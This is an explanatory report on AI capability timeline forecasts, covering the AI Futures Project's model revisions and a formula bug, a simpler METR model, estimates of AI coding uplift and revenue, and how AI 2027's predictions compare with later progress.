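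Six months later, FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) moved its forecast from 2032 to 2031. The research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and friction with government still seemed real, but its author had begun to doubt that they would slow development much. The friction with government had taken an unexpected form in February 2026, when the US defence secretary declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that a judge later blocked. In April, Anthropic announced a model with far stronger hacking skills, which it attributed to general improvements in coding and reasoning.

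## Why did the December 2025 model put the date years later?

The date moved mainly because, in the new model, AI speeds up research much less before the milestone than it did in the old ones. The code that calculated those early speedups in 2025 contained a mistake, and the method behind it left out some of the limits on research.

### Speedups on the way to the milestone

Lifland and Jurkovic measured the distance to a superhuman coder in months of progress at the 2024 pace. In the time-horizon model, that distance was about 60 months with Lifland's inputs. The simulation then moved forward a day at a time, and the more AI had advanced, the more it sped up the next day's research. Only the algorithmic half of progress sped up, so when AI tripled the pace of algorithmic work, overall progress was twice as fast.

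The bug mentioned earlier made the modeled speedup from AI too large between its starting value of 1.1 and its final value of 8.5. Lifland had assumed that doubling AI's contribution is about equally hard at every level, so going from a 10% speedup to 20% takes about as much progress as going from 100% to 200%. The halfway speedup should therefore be 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), but the code calculated √(1.1 × 8.5).

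| Share of the distance covered | Intended speedup | Speedup in the code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| A quarter | 1.29 | 1.83 |
| Half | 1.87 | 3.06 |
| Three quarters | 3.55 | 5.10 |
| All | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Both versions start and finish at the right values, so checking the inputs would not have revealed the mistake. Sixty months of progress takes about 39 months with the intended speedups and about 31 with the coded ones. The difference of roughly eight months is close to the nine months that Lifland and Kokotajlo found when they corrected the code and reran the full simulation.

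One reader had guessed in advance that help from AI would make the superhuman coder arrive about 1.5 times faster. The intended formula gives almost exactly that figure, but the code gave about 1.9.

titotal exposed the problem by running the formula backwards. Before language models could help with research, the speedup should have been exactly 1. But a number that grows by a constant factor also shrinks by a constant factor in reverse, and with Lifland's figures it drops below 1 less than three months of progress before the simulation starts. titotal's graph put it at around 0.6 in 2022, as though AI had been getting in researchers' way. Jurkovic had estimated that the AI tools of 2022 to 2024 made algorithmic progress 3 to 30% faster, so without them it should have been only a little slower.

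titotal concluded that the formula was a bad one. In their *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland and Kokotajlo explained that it wasn't the formula Lifland had meant to use. The best evidence for this is that the original code stores each speedup as the amount above 1, an odd choice for someone who wanted to work with the whole number.

The intended formula can't fall below 1, however far back in time it is applied. As a further check, Lifland and Kokotajlo collected six people's estimates of how much past models had sped up research, before looking at what the formula implied. The corrected curve came close to these estimates. This is a weak test, because all six had worked on the forecast or with the group, and nobody had measured the speedups directly.

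The check also revealed a smaller inconsistency. The model measured progress relative to 2024, but its starting speedup of 1.1 for early 2025 was relative to having no AI. The team estimated that AI had already sped up research by a factor of 1.03 to 1.08 during 2024, so the model counted part of the benefit twice.

### Diminishing returns

In May 2025, Lifland had already changed the models so that AI's help sped up progress less, following suggestions from Peter Johnson. The original models assumed that if AI doubled the pace of research, software would keep improving twice as fast forever, even though the easiest improvements run out first. In the revised version, each doubling of total research effort to date brings the same amount of progress.

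Suppose a company's accumulated research doubles every year, and AI then permanently doubles the amount of research it does. Under the original assumption, the company makes 20 years' worth of progress in the next ten years. Under the revised one, it makes about 1.6 years' worth in the first year but only 11 years' worth in ten. Doing twice the research eventually adds just one extra doubling of accumulated research, or one year of progress, so AI's contribution has to keep growing for the company to get further ahead of where it would have been without AI.

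This correction moved the median 13 months later in the time-horizon model and 8 months later in the benchmarks-and-gaps model. Lifland's other changes were smaller and partly cancelled out:

- Allowing for uncertainty about how much of AI progress comes from software added three months to the time-horizon model and two to the other.
- Raising software's share from 50% to 55% took off one month and three months, respectively.
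- New forecasts of growth in research staff and computing power added four months and two months to the benchmarks-and-gaps model. They had no effect on the time-horizon model, probably because its median came before growth was due to slow.

The May changes moved the time-horizon model's median 18 months later, to February 2029. The code still contained the faulty formula, and fixing it added another nine months, moving the median to November 2029.

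### How the new model works

In the 2025 models, the forecasters extended a trend and then multiplied the pace by a speedup. For the December model, AI Futures Project tried to represent the research process that produces the speedup. Up to the automated coder, the model is a loop:

1. The company divides its computing power between training new models, running experiments and running AI coders.
2. AI does a growing share of the coding tasks, and human coders concentrate on the rest. More work on one task makes up for very little missing work on another, so the tasks AI can't do hold back the whole.
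3. Coding labour and computing power together determine how many experiments the company gets through, and research taste determines how much it gains from each.
4. The results make the company's software more efficient, although each improvement is harder to find than the last.
5. More efficient software and bigger training runs raise effective compute, and the next AI can do a larger share of the coding.

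Output grows more slowly than the number of coders working side by side. In the model, a hundred times as much coding labour has about the same effect as making the existing coders ten times faster.

Getting a date from the loop also requires an estimate of how much effective compute an automated coder needs. Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson estimated the requirements in their earlier models by comparison with the human brain. AI Futures Project uses METR's time horizons instead. It works out how much horizons have grown with each increase in effective compute, then extends that relationship to find the level of effective compute at which the horizon is long enough for an automated coder. The predicted date is when the company's effective compute reaches that level.

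Time horizons have no other role in the model. How much AI helps before the milestone depends on the share of coding it can do, which the team set to match its estimate of current coding uplift. The simulation also starts in 2012, so anyone can compare its results with what has happened since, a check that would have revealed the earlier mistake.

Lifland's median estimate of the horizon an automated coder needs was about 125 years. In April he had chosen 10 years for the superhuman coder, which is the harder milestone. The increase adds relatively little to the progress required, because growth in the median case is again superexponential. Each doubling of the horizon needs 8% less progress than the one before, measured in tenfold increases in effective compute. Going from 30 minutes, which is close to GPT-5's horizon, to 125 years takes 19 doublings. Together they need as much progress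 as 10 doublings would at the initial rate, and the stretch from 10 years to 125 accounts for less than one of those 10.

Some readers still thought the requirement was far too high. One calculated that an engineer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career programming does only ten years of programming, and guessed that an 80% horizon of a month might be enough. Another pointed out that METR tests models with simple, general-purpose tools. A company could build tools that split a large job into pieces and check each one, so a model with a much shorter measured horizon might complete the whole job.

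In the discussion, AI Futures Project accepted that it was reasonable to assume a steady exponential and a lower requirement, and noted that people can enter those assumptions in the model. It also agreed that better tools might justify a somewhat lower requirement. But METR had since tried other tools, including Claude Code, and had become more confident that its own tests showed what models could do.

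### Where the five years came from

To compare the models, AI Futures Project set every input to Lifland's median and used the superhuman coder as the milestone in both. The April time-horizon model then gives January 2027 if horizons grow superexponentially and September 2028 if they grow exponentially. The new model gives December 2031. Its median case also has superexponential growth, so the team explained the larger gap, the roughly five years between January 2027 and December 2031.

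| Change | Approximate delay | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| New estimates for the inputs | 1 year | 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than expected |
| Less help from AI before the milestone | 2 years | Diminishing returns to research, and smaller speedups from early AI |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year | New projections for the leading company |
| Computing power for experiments | 1 year | The old model counted only labour as an input to software progress |

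Correcting the faulty formula accounts for about half of the reduction in early speedups. The rest comes from a change of judgment, because even the intended formula gave larger speedups from AI before the milestone than the new model does.

The December 2025 model counts computing power as an input to software research, so a shortage of chips slows progress more than it did in the old model. Slower growth in computing power now holds back the search for better algorithms as well as training runs, whereas in the old model it held back training runs but not that search.

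The delays also reinforce one another. In the model, computing power and staff grow more slowly in later years, so anything that pushes the milestone past the late 2020s also pushes it into a period of slower progress. Because the size of each delay depends on the others, dividing the total into whole years for each cause is somewhat artificial.

AI Futures Project said that improving the model had changed its views more than new evidence had, and the breakdown supports this. The clearest new evidence, the slow growth of 80% time horizons, accounts for about 0.6 of the five years. That estimate may be too high, because it leaves out the strong 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Changes to how the model represents research account for about three years. The other 1.4 years are harder to classify. For example, a lower forecast of a company's future computing power is neither a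 corrected mistake nor an observation of what AI can do.

Correcting mistakes in the April model also accounts for much of the five-year delay. The April model's median date for the superhuman coder was August 2027, and the December model's is about five years later. But the corrections had already moved the April model's median to November 2029, less than three years before the December model's.

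The known mistakes in the April model had all made the date too early. Lifland moved the new model's median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly in case that model also contained unknown mistakes or companies ran short of training data. He allowed less for mistakes than before because the team had tested the new model much more thoroughly.

Kokotajlo's intuition favored an earlier date than the model's, because coding agents had improved so much in the previous year that he found it hard to believe the automated coder was more than five years off. He still gave his intuition some weight, but he decided it was probably wrong and mostly followed the model. The forecasts made during 2026 suggest he should have given his intuition more weight. The new model was right to include diminishing returns and limited chips, but including them didn't make its date accurate.

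### Does a simpler model agree?

In February 2026, the METR researcher Thomas Kwa tested whether the forecast depended on the model's complexity. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* describes a model with 8 parameters instead of 33, which took Kwa about 15 hours to build and write up. Its main equation is

growth in S = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β).

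S is the efficiency of AI software, L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so each of those tasks gets twice as many people when AI does half of all tasks, and a hundred times as many when it does 99%. The exponent α measures how much extra labour helps, ζ measures how much extra computing power helps, and β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find.

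The share f rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Kwa estimates that raising f from 50% to 73% takes a 4.5-fold to 67-fold increase in effective compute.

The midpoints of these ranges give a quick check on the date. AI could do about 37.5% of research tasks in January 2026, and reaching 99% takes roughly a two-million-fold increase in effective compute. Software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. At that pace, the increase takes a little under six years, until autumn 2031. Kwa's simulation also accounts for AI's help with research and for slower growth in computing power and staff after 2029. Its median date is in 2032, given as "late 2032" in one place and "mid-2032" in another.

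Automation has a surprisingly small effect in this model. With the same middle values, raising automation from 50% to 99% gives each remaining task 50 times as many people but makes research only about 2.3 times faster. Growth in computing power contributes more to research than growth in labour does.

Several of Kwa's assumptions delay the date: AI never automates the last few tasks, nothing can substitute for those tasks, and AI's abilities don't grow superexponentially. The model also doesn't include research taste as a separate skill, so AI can't gain from having far better taste than people. Even so, most runs give 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035.

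The match with the AI Futures Model is encouraging but loose, because 99% automation and the automated coder are different milestones. The 99% milestone is harder to reach in one respect, since it covers all of AI research. But in Kwa's model, an AI that can do 99% of the tasks could make no progress without people, because nothing can replace the last 1%, so it would fail the layoff test. The two models also aren't independent. Kwa took many of the parameter values from other forecasting models or from asking around, and the model's projection of computing power after 2030 approximates AI Futures Project's own.

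Kwa concluded that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. In Kwa's model, a later date requires both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns. A member of the AI Futures team replied that the model's probability of 99% automation before 2040 seemed implausibly high. The reply is persuasive because Kwa drew the main estimates independently, so several are rarely unfavourable at once. In reality, if current methods can't learn some important part of research, that could both slow automation and make improvements hard to find.

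Kwa's main criticism of the AI Futures Model was that one parameter could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. This parameter, the growth factor, sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. Getting from 30 minutes to 125 years takes 19 doublings. If each needs 15% less progress than the one before, the total is about 6 times the progress needed for the first doubling. If each needs 8% less, the total is 10 times, and if doublings never get easier, it is 19 times. Larger totals also extend the forecast into years when computing power is expected to grow more slowly. By METR's figures, a tenfold increase takes 2.4 years at the pace expected until 2029, but would take more than three years at the pace expected for 2030.

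A toy model that Kokotajlo used to defend superexponential growth shows why this parameter is hard to estimate. Suppose a person starts a project with 0 points and gains 10 an hour, while an AI starts with 20 points but gains only 8 an hour. The person catches up after 10 hours, so the AI's time horizon is 10 hours. If the AI improves to 9 points an hour, its horizon is 20 hours. At 9.9 points an hour it is 200 hours, and at 10 the person never catches up.

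A reader objected that performance doesn't keep rising steadily, because people and AI both run out of useful things to do. Kokotajlo agreed but said the conclusion also holds for curves that flatten. The example supports superexponential growth, but it also supports Kwa's case, because a tiny error in estimating how fast the AI gains points enormously changes its estimated horizon.

Kwa thought that even rough estimates of how much AI speeds up work would narrow the range of dates more than time horizons could. The member of the AI Futures team doubted this, and thought there might already be evidence against dates as late as 2049. They eventually agreed that by the end of 2026, a forecast based directly on this speedup could plausibly be better than one based on time horizons.

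## Can the date be read from how much AI speeds up engineers, or from revenue?

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead of the AI Futures team made the kind of forecast that Kwa had argued for. They kept time horizons as one way of predicting when the automated coder will arrive and added two more: extrapolating the trend in coding uplift and extrapolating the trend in the leading AI company's revenue.

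The AI Futures Project's April update had shown why time horizons weren't enough. Kokotajlo had lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, even though software engineering hadn't become any easier. The project attributed the change to the "impressiveness" of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Cutting the requirement to a third removes about 1.6 doublings. At his new estimate of four months per doubling, that is a little over six months, or roughly a third of the shift in his median date.

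The change is defensible, because forecasters have to guess how much real work a given time horizon corresponds to, and using a model whose horizon METR has measured can inform that guess. If Opus 4.6 did more real engineering than Kokotajlo expected from its horizon, a shorter horizon may be enough for the whole job. But the model's score was also part of the evidence that horizons were doubling faster, so the same model influenced both halves of the calculation. The required horizon was also still a guess. Lifland's December estimate of 125 years is about seven doublings above Kokotajlo's one year, a difference of about 28 months if each doubling takes four months.

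### Extending the trend in uplift

The new method that Lifland and colleagues prefer tracks uplift minus 1, the part of an engineer's speed that comes from AI. As in the corrected formula from the 2025 models, only this part grows. In the simplest version, it keeps doubling at a steady rate until uplift reaches the level that corresponds to an automated coder. The wait is then

doubling time × log₂((uplift at the milestone − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)).

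Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months for AI's contribution (the uplift minus 1), and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives. AI's contribution therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

The choice of threshold matters much less here than it does with time horizons. The full AI Futures Model gives a median of 32, and using that instead of 20 would make the predicted date only three and a half months later. The estimate of present uplift matters more. The table keeps the threshold at 20 and changes the other two inputs.

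| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Wait | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 5 months | 8.9 | 44 months | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 6.6 | 33 months | Spring 2029 |
| 1.75 | 5 months | 4.7 | 23 months | Summer 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 4.2 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | 2.7 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | 2.7 | 9 months | May 2027 |

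The predicted date is most sensitive to the uplift estimate when uplift is low. An engineer would hardly notice the difference between an uplift of 1.04 and one of 1.2, but AI adds five times as much at 1.2 (0.2 rather than 0.04), which moves the predicted date a year earlier. Going from 2 to 4 moves it only eight months earlier.

The full model lets the doubling time change. As AI takes over more coding tasks, people concentrate on the few that remain, so uplift rises faster near the end. AI also starts to speed up its own improvement. Partly for these reasons, Kokotajlo's overall median, November 2027, was half a year earlier than the date from the simple calculation. Halstead suggested that uplift might instead grow more slowly, because AI's judgment and trustworthiness could improve more slowly than its technical skill and become the main limit on how much engineers gain from it.

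A reader of the forecast raised the more basic objection that uplift measures what people and AI achieve together, while an automated coder has to work without people. The reader therefore thought that evidence of AI working independently should count for much more than any speedup.

The model deals with this by assuming that the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve that would level off above 100%, so AI can do every task at a finite level of capability. The team thinks it unrealistic that people would always be better at some important coding task. That seems reasonable over the long run, but it doesn't show that AI will be able to do the last tasks when uplift reaches 20 or 32. If AI were slow to gain one necessary skill, uplift could pass either figure while the company still needed its engineers.

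### What happened when METR ran experiments

Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound on present uplift because of an experiment by METR (2026). In an earlier experiment, experienced open-source developers had taken 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The new experiment started in August 2025 with 10 of those developers and 47 new ones. They listed more than 800 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

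This time AI seemed to help. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, an uplift of about 1.2, and the new ones took 4% less, an uplift of about 1.04. Both confidence intervals extend to 9% more time, so neither result rules out zero effect. The interval for the returning developers also extends to 38% less time, an uplift of about 1.6.

METR doesn't trust these numbers much, because the people and tasks that would have shown the largest gains were often missing. Some developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Another finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to work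 without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to estimate how much the mix of developers and tasks affected METR's result. It put the overall speedup at about 6%, and at 5 to 25% depending on the kind of work. Even with values deliberately chosen to favour high speedups, the estimate was only 20%. But reweighting the tasks METR observed can't account for tasks that developers never submitted.

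The experiment is better evidence about late 2025 than about August 2026. Its participants worked on open-source projects, not inside an AI company, and their tools were several months older than the ones Kokotajlo was asking about. An uplift of 1.04 in August would mean that the big improvements in coding agents since the experiment had added almost nothing. That is hard to believe, so the spring 2030 date in the table is more a test of the method's sensitivity than a serious forecast.

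### What AI company staff report

The other evidence comes from staff surveys, several of which Anthropic has published in its system cards, the documents it issues with new models to describe how it tested them. Lifland and colleagues read these as showing a rise in coding uplift from 1.25 in September 2025 to 4 in April 2026. The speed added by AI (the uplift minus 1) would then have grown twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, in about seven months, doubling about every two months.

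They lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the April model, Claude Mythos Preview, was well above Anthropic's long-term trend on a combined index of benchmarks. The correction in effect treats the model as if it had arrived five or six months later. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of respect for the views of Lifland and Greenblatt.

The two surveys differ in ways that make the comparison unreliable. In the first, described in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, seven researchers each spent more than two hours testing the model on their own work, taking notes and keeping transcripts. One gave no number, and the others estimated gains of 15, 20, 20, 30, 40 and about 100%. The figure of 1.25 is the median of those six answers. Lifland and colleagues add that Anthropic had picked the researchers from among its heaviest Claude Code users.

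In the second survey, Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than they would be with no AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean "on the order of 4×". According to METR (2026), this was a Slack poll of 130 people. The first figure came from only a handful of people, after deliberate testing.

They also use different kinds of average, but this makes little difference. Using the geometric mean of the six September answers, 1.35, would change the uncorrected doubling time from 2 months to about 2.3.

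Anthropic surveyed 16 staff about how much Claude Opus 4.6 raised their productivity. Their estimates ranged from 1.3x to 8x, with a median of 2x. METR observed in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic based its judgment of the model's abilities mainly on this small survey.

Kokotajlo accepted that Anthropic's employees probably overestimate their uplift, but argued that this wouldn't affect the growth rate unless the bias had increased significantly. That is true if people always exaggerate AI's contribution by the same proportion, but not if they exaggerate it by a fixed amount. In METR's first experiment, developers overestimated the effect of AI on their working time by an average of 40 percentage points. If Anthropic's employees were off by that much in September 2025, there was no speedup then that could start doubling.

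The bias may also have grown as people changed which tasks they take on. Suppose an academic spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. METR calculates that this alone gives a speedup of 0.9 + 30 × 0.1 = 3.9, even if AI makes no difference to the rest of the week. But the academic might not have built the website without AI, and it might be worth very little. Better agents make more such side projects possible, so reported speedups can rise much faster than the value of the work.

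METR tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. Value is closer to what the layoff test requires, since a company decides whom it can do without based on what they contribute.

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and more than a third of the respondents were academics or PhD students. METR checked seven respondents who reported at least tenfold gains in value on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group it looked at, possibly because they knew about the earlier experiment.

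The survey is still a useful check on growth because the same people answered the same question about three dates. Their median estimates were 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and 2.5 for March 2027. The first two imply that AI's contribution doubled about every seven months. The last two imply a doubling time of about 20 months, which would move Kokotajlo's date to late 2033. People often underestimate exponential growth, so the 2027 figure deserves little weight. The seven-month estimate depends on memory, but it is at least about the past. It would put the automated coder in early 2029.

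In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt responded to the Anthropic poll by asking what the 4 meant. It could mean that the company would be equally happy with AI or with staff who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times faster without it. It could also mean that the company would need four times as many people without AI, which is a weaker claim because extra people are less useful than faster ones. Or it might only mean that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI.

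By the first and most demanding meaning, Greenblatt guessed the true figure was about 1.55 for all of Anthropic's technical work and 1.75 for research engineering. He had little confidence in the exact numbers, but thought well-informed employees would also give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. If he came to believe the figure was 4, his median forecast for the automated coder would move from four years away to about 1.3 years. Most of that change would come from learning that AI was already much further along than he had thought.

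Greenblatt also guessed that Claude Opus 4.5, which came out about four and a half months before Mythos Preview, gave an overall uplift of about 1.3. Going from 1.3 to 1.55 in that time implies a doubling time of about five months, the same as Kokotajlo's. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Kokotajlo was partly deferring to Greenblatt.

Anthropic's conclusions support a figure well below 4. It estimated that doubling the overall pace of its AI progress would take an uplift of about 40, roughly ten times the one in its poll. Greenblatt thinks an uplift of about 5 would be enough, because more productive researchers can get more out of the same computing power. Kokotajlo expects AI to be capable of replacing the entire coding staff when the uplift reaches 20. If Anthropic's estimate is right, its poll probably didn't measure the uplift that the AI Futures Model uses, and putting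 the poll's number into that model would give a date that is far too early.

In a separate survey about the same model, only one of 18 staff thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Anthropic also followed up early claims that the model had made major research contributions by itself, and found that the contributions were real but smaller than first thought. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. These findings fit the reader's objection, since staff can report large gains from an AI that is nowhere near replacing them.

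Newer measurements from inside the company are scarce. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes internal measures that combine productivity estimates with data on how staff use AI, but the company kept most of the numbers private for competitive reasons. It reported that its work had sped up meaningfully, though "well short" of a sustained doubling of overall progress, and that most of the gain was in engineering rather than research judgment.

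According to the same document, Mythos 5 was about as far above the old benchmark trend as Mythos Preview had been, which suggests a single jump followed by progress at the usual pace. That supports using the longer doubling time, 3.5 months, in the correction for Mythos Preview. But METR's November estimate that Anthropic was moving at about twice its historical rate supports a shorter one.

Taking the April poll literally gives an even earlier date than the table, because the table counts from August and staff were reporting an uplift of 4 in April. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the automated coder would arrive in January 2027, and Anthropic's engineers would already be working about 16 times faster than without AI. An uplift between 1.5 and 3 in August seems far more plausible. With a doubling time of five months, the automated coder would then arrive between the end of 2027 and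 the autumn of 2028.

### Extending revenue

The third method assumes that companies pay more for more capable AI. AI Futures Project compares the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The team extends this relationship to the revenue the team would expect of a company that had just built an automated coder.

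In August, the index was rising by about 15 points a year, so the past relationship between the index and revenue implies revenue growth of tenfold a year. Anthropic had sustained that rate for several years. Claude Code alone reached an annualised revenue of $2.5 billion in February 2026, nine months after its release. The team still expected growth to slow soon and used median rates of five to seven times a year.

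Suppose the leading company would have to earn 20 times its present revenue. That would take about 16 months if revenue grew tenfold a year and 20 months if it grew sixfold. If it had to earn 100 times as much, sixfold growth would take 31 months. As with uplift, a large error in the threshold causes a moderate error in the date.

Outsiders can see revenue, and measuring it doesn't require anyone to imagine a working week without AI. Linking it to the index also lets the forecast slow down if a shortage of data centres slows AI progress. But revenue is the least direct of the three measures. A company can earn more by moving chips from research to serving customers, by raising its profit margins or by selling an existing model to more people, none of which brings an automated coder closer. It can also earn less than its technology would allow. Anthropic initially offered Mythos Preview, its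 most capable model, only to selected organisations, which limited the model's effect on sales.

The revenue threshold is also hard to justify, because an automated coder is defined by what it can do inside one company, and that doesn't imply any particular amount of revenue. Customers might pay a lot for AI that still needs engineers to supervise it, or a company might build an automated coder and use it privately for months before selling it. The past correlation between revenue and the index can't justify the threshold either, because both have risen steadily, and any two steadily rising quantities will appear closely related.

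### Does it matter that the three methods agree?

Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue gave him "basically the same answer, independently". He had guessed the inputs without working out the dates in his head, and he took the agreement as a reason to be somewhat more confident.

The three kinds of data are partly independent. METR can mismeasure a time horizon without affecting Anthropic's sales, and engineers can exaggerate their uplift without affecting METR's measurements or Anthropic's sales. If the methods had given 2027, 2035 and 2050, we would have had good reason to doubt all of them, so their agreement is some evidence for their estimates.

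Agreement between the three methods is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate forecasts would be, because the same people chose the inputs. Each method needs a guess about what level of its measure corresponds to an automated coder, and a forecaster who already expects one in about two years may find guesses that lead to that date more natural. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they might have been "subconsciously biased". They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, except that Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift inputs.

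The forecasters had also adjusted some of the inputs away from the raw data. Kokotajlo used a doubling time of 5 months for uplift, while the corrected surveys gave 3.5, and the team assumed that revenue would grow five- to sevenfold a year, while Anthropic's had grown tenfold. Both adjustments may be sensible, but they make the dates depend partly on the forecasters' judgment. All three methods also use the same model, with the same projections of computing power and research staff. If those projections are too high, all three dates will be too early.

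Lifland used the same three methods as Kokotajlo, but with his own inputs, weights and final adjustments, and his overall median was more than two years later. The predicted date therefore still depended heavily on the forecaster, even if it had come to depend less on the method.

A fairer test would have each person set the inputs for only one method, without knowing what the others had chosen. Better measurements of uplift would help even more, because they can distinguish between the forecasts within months. The group's November forecast implies that the automated coder arrives by the end of 2027. Starting from an uplift of 2 in August 2026, that requires AI's contribution to double about every 3.8 months, which would bring uplift to about 5 by April 2027. Uplift would be about 4 by then with Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months, and a little over 3 with the seven months implied by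 METR's survey.

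## Is AI progress running ahead of the scenario or behind it?

Until the autumn of 2026, AI progress was behind AI 2027, according to its authors' grading. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, they concluded that AI's speedup of AI research, the trend their story depends on most, was five months ahead of the scenario.

### How the authors grade the scenario

AI 2027 puts numbers and dates on many things besides coding, so it can be checked against events before the superhuman coder is due. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) divides the progress made on each quantity by the progress the scenario predicted. A result of 1 means the quantity is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast as predicted.

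SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI can fix real bugs in open-source software. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best model reached only 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or about a fifth of the predicted pace.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that AI progress was running at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace overall. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. But its valuation was $500 billion in October 2025, and AI 2027 had predicted that level for June. Computing power was mostly on schedule, although they doubted that any company had done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025.

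The answer for time horizons depends on the version of the forecast. METR's 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the April 2025 model at the scenario's speed, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the team's graph, which was drawn incorrectly. The model was almost exactly right, but someone who knew the forecast only from the graph would conclude that progress was about a third slower than predicted.

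Other forecasters made some of the same mistakes. The median forecast in AI Digest's survey had SWE-bench Verified reaching 88% by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI gives the actual score as 81%. The same forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and it was $30.4 billion. Whether AI is ahead of or behind forecasts on one measure is therefore not a reliable guide to the others.

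The overall grade also depends on the kind of average. Lifland and Kokotajlo sorted their predictions into categories, and the averages across categories ranged from 58% to 66%. The average of the individual predictions is 75%, and their median is 84%. For example, suppose one category has nine predictions at 90% and another has a single prediction at 20%. The average of the categories is 55%, but the average of the predictions is 83%.

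Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer to average categories. That makes sense if predictions in the same category tend to be right or wrong together, but it can give a single unreliable estimate as much weight as a category with plenty of data.

Neither average gives extra weight to the quantities that matter most for the milestone. The most relevant of these, the AI research speedup, was well behind the scenario, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was close to what they had originally assumed for the start of the scenario.

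By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the overall pace of progress at 70 to 90% of the scenario's. Part of the rise may come from a change in which predictions they graded. They dropped older ones, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where the prediction for SWE-bench Verified had missed badly. But they also dropped the late-2025 predictions about computing power, which had mostly been accurate, so the net effect is unclear.

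Their biggest miss by then was public concern about AI, which had hardly risen in the survey they used for grading, though they suspected they had picked a poor measure. The scenario's chapter on mid-2026 also has the Chinese government consolidating the country's AI projects, which doesn't seem to have happened. Nor did they think Anthropic or OpenAI was as secure against criminal hackers and insiders as OpenBrain is in that chapter. The chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", is more relevant here and held up much better.

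### From a pace to a date

If AI progress continues at a constant fraction of the scenario's pace, dividing the scenario's time to a milestone by that fraction gives the actual time. AI 2027 gives no date for an automated coder, which is easier to build than the superhuman coder of March 2027. The start of 2027, 21 months after the scenario came out, is a reasonable guess, and it reproduces its authors' results. At 75% of the scenario's pace, 21 months of progress takes 28 months, so the automated coder arrives in August 2027, close to the authors' "mid-2027". At 60%, it takes 35 months and arrives in early 2028. The superhuman coder would arrive around November 2027 at the 75% pace.

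In the scenario, getting from full coding automation to superintelligence takes a year. An earlier version of this calculation, in February, found that at 65% of the scenario's pace, this period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which the division leaves out, and the period moved to mid-2028 to mid-2030. The August date matches the plain division, so a similar allowance would probably move it into 2028. Kokotajlo gave the method little weight and moved his forecast for the automated coder only one month earlier because of it.

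It is also strange to assume a constant fraction when the scenario has research speeding up several-fold during 2027. Benchmark scores and revenues from 2025 can't show whether that speedup has begun. METR tried to find out by looking inside a company.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

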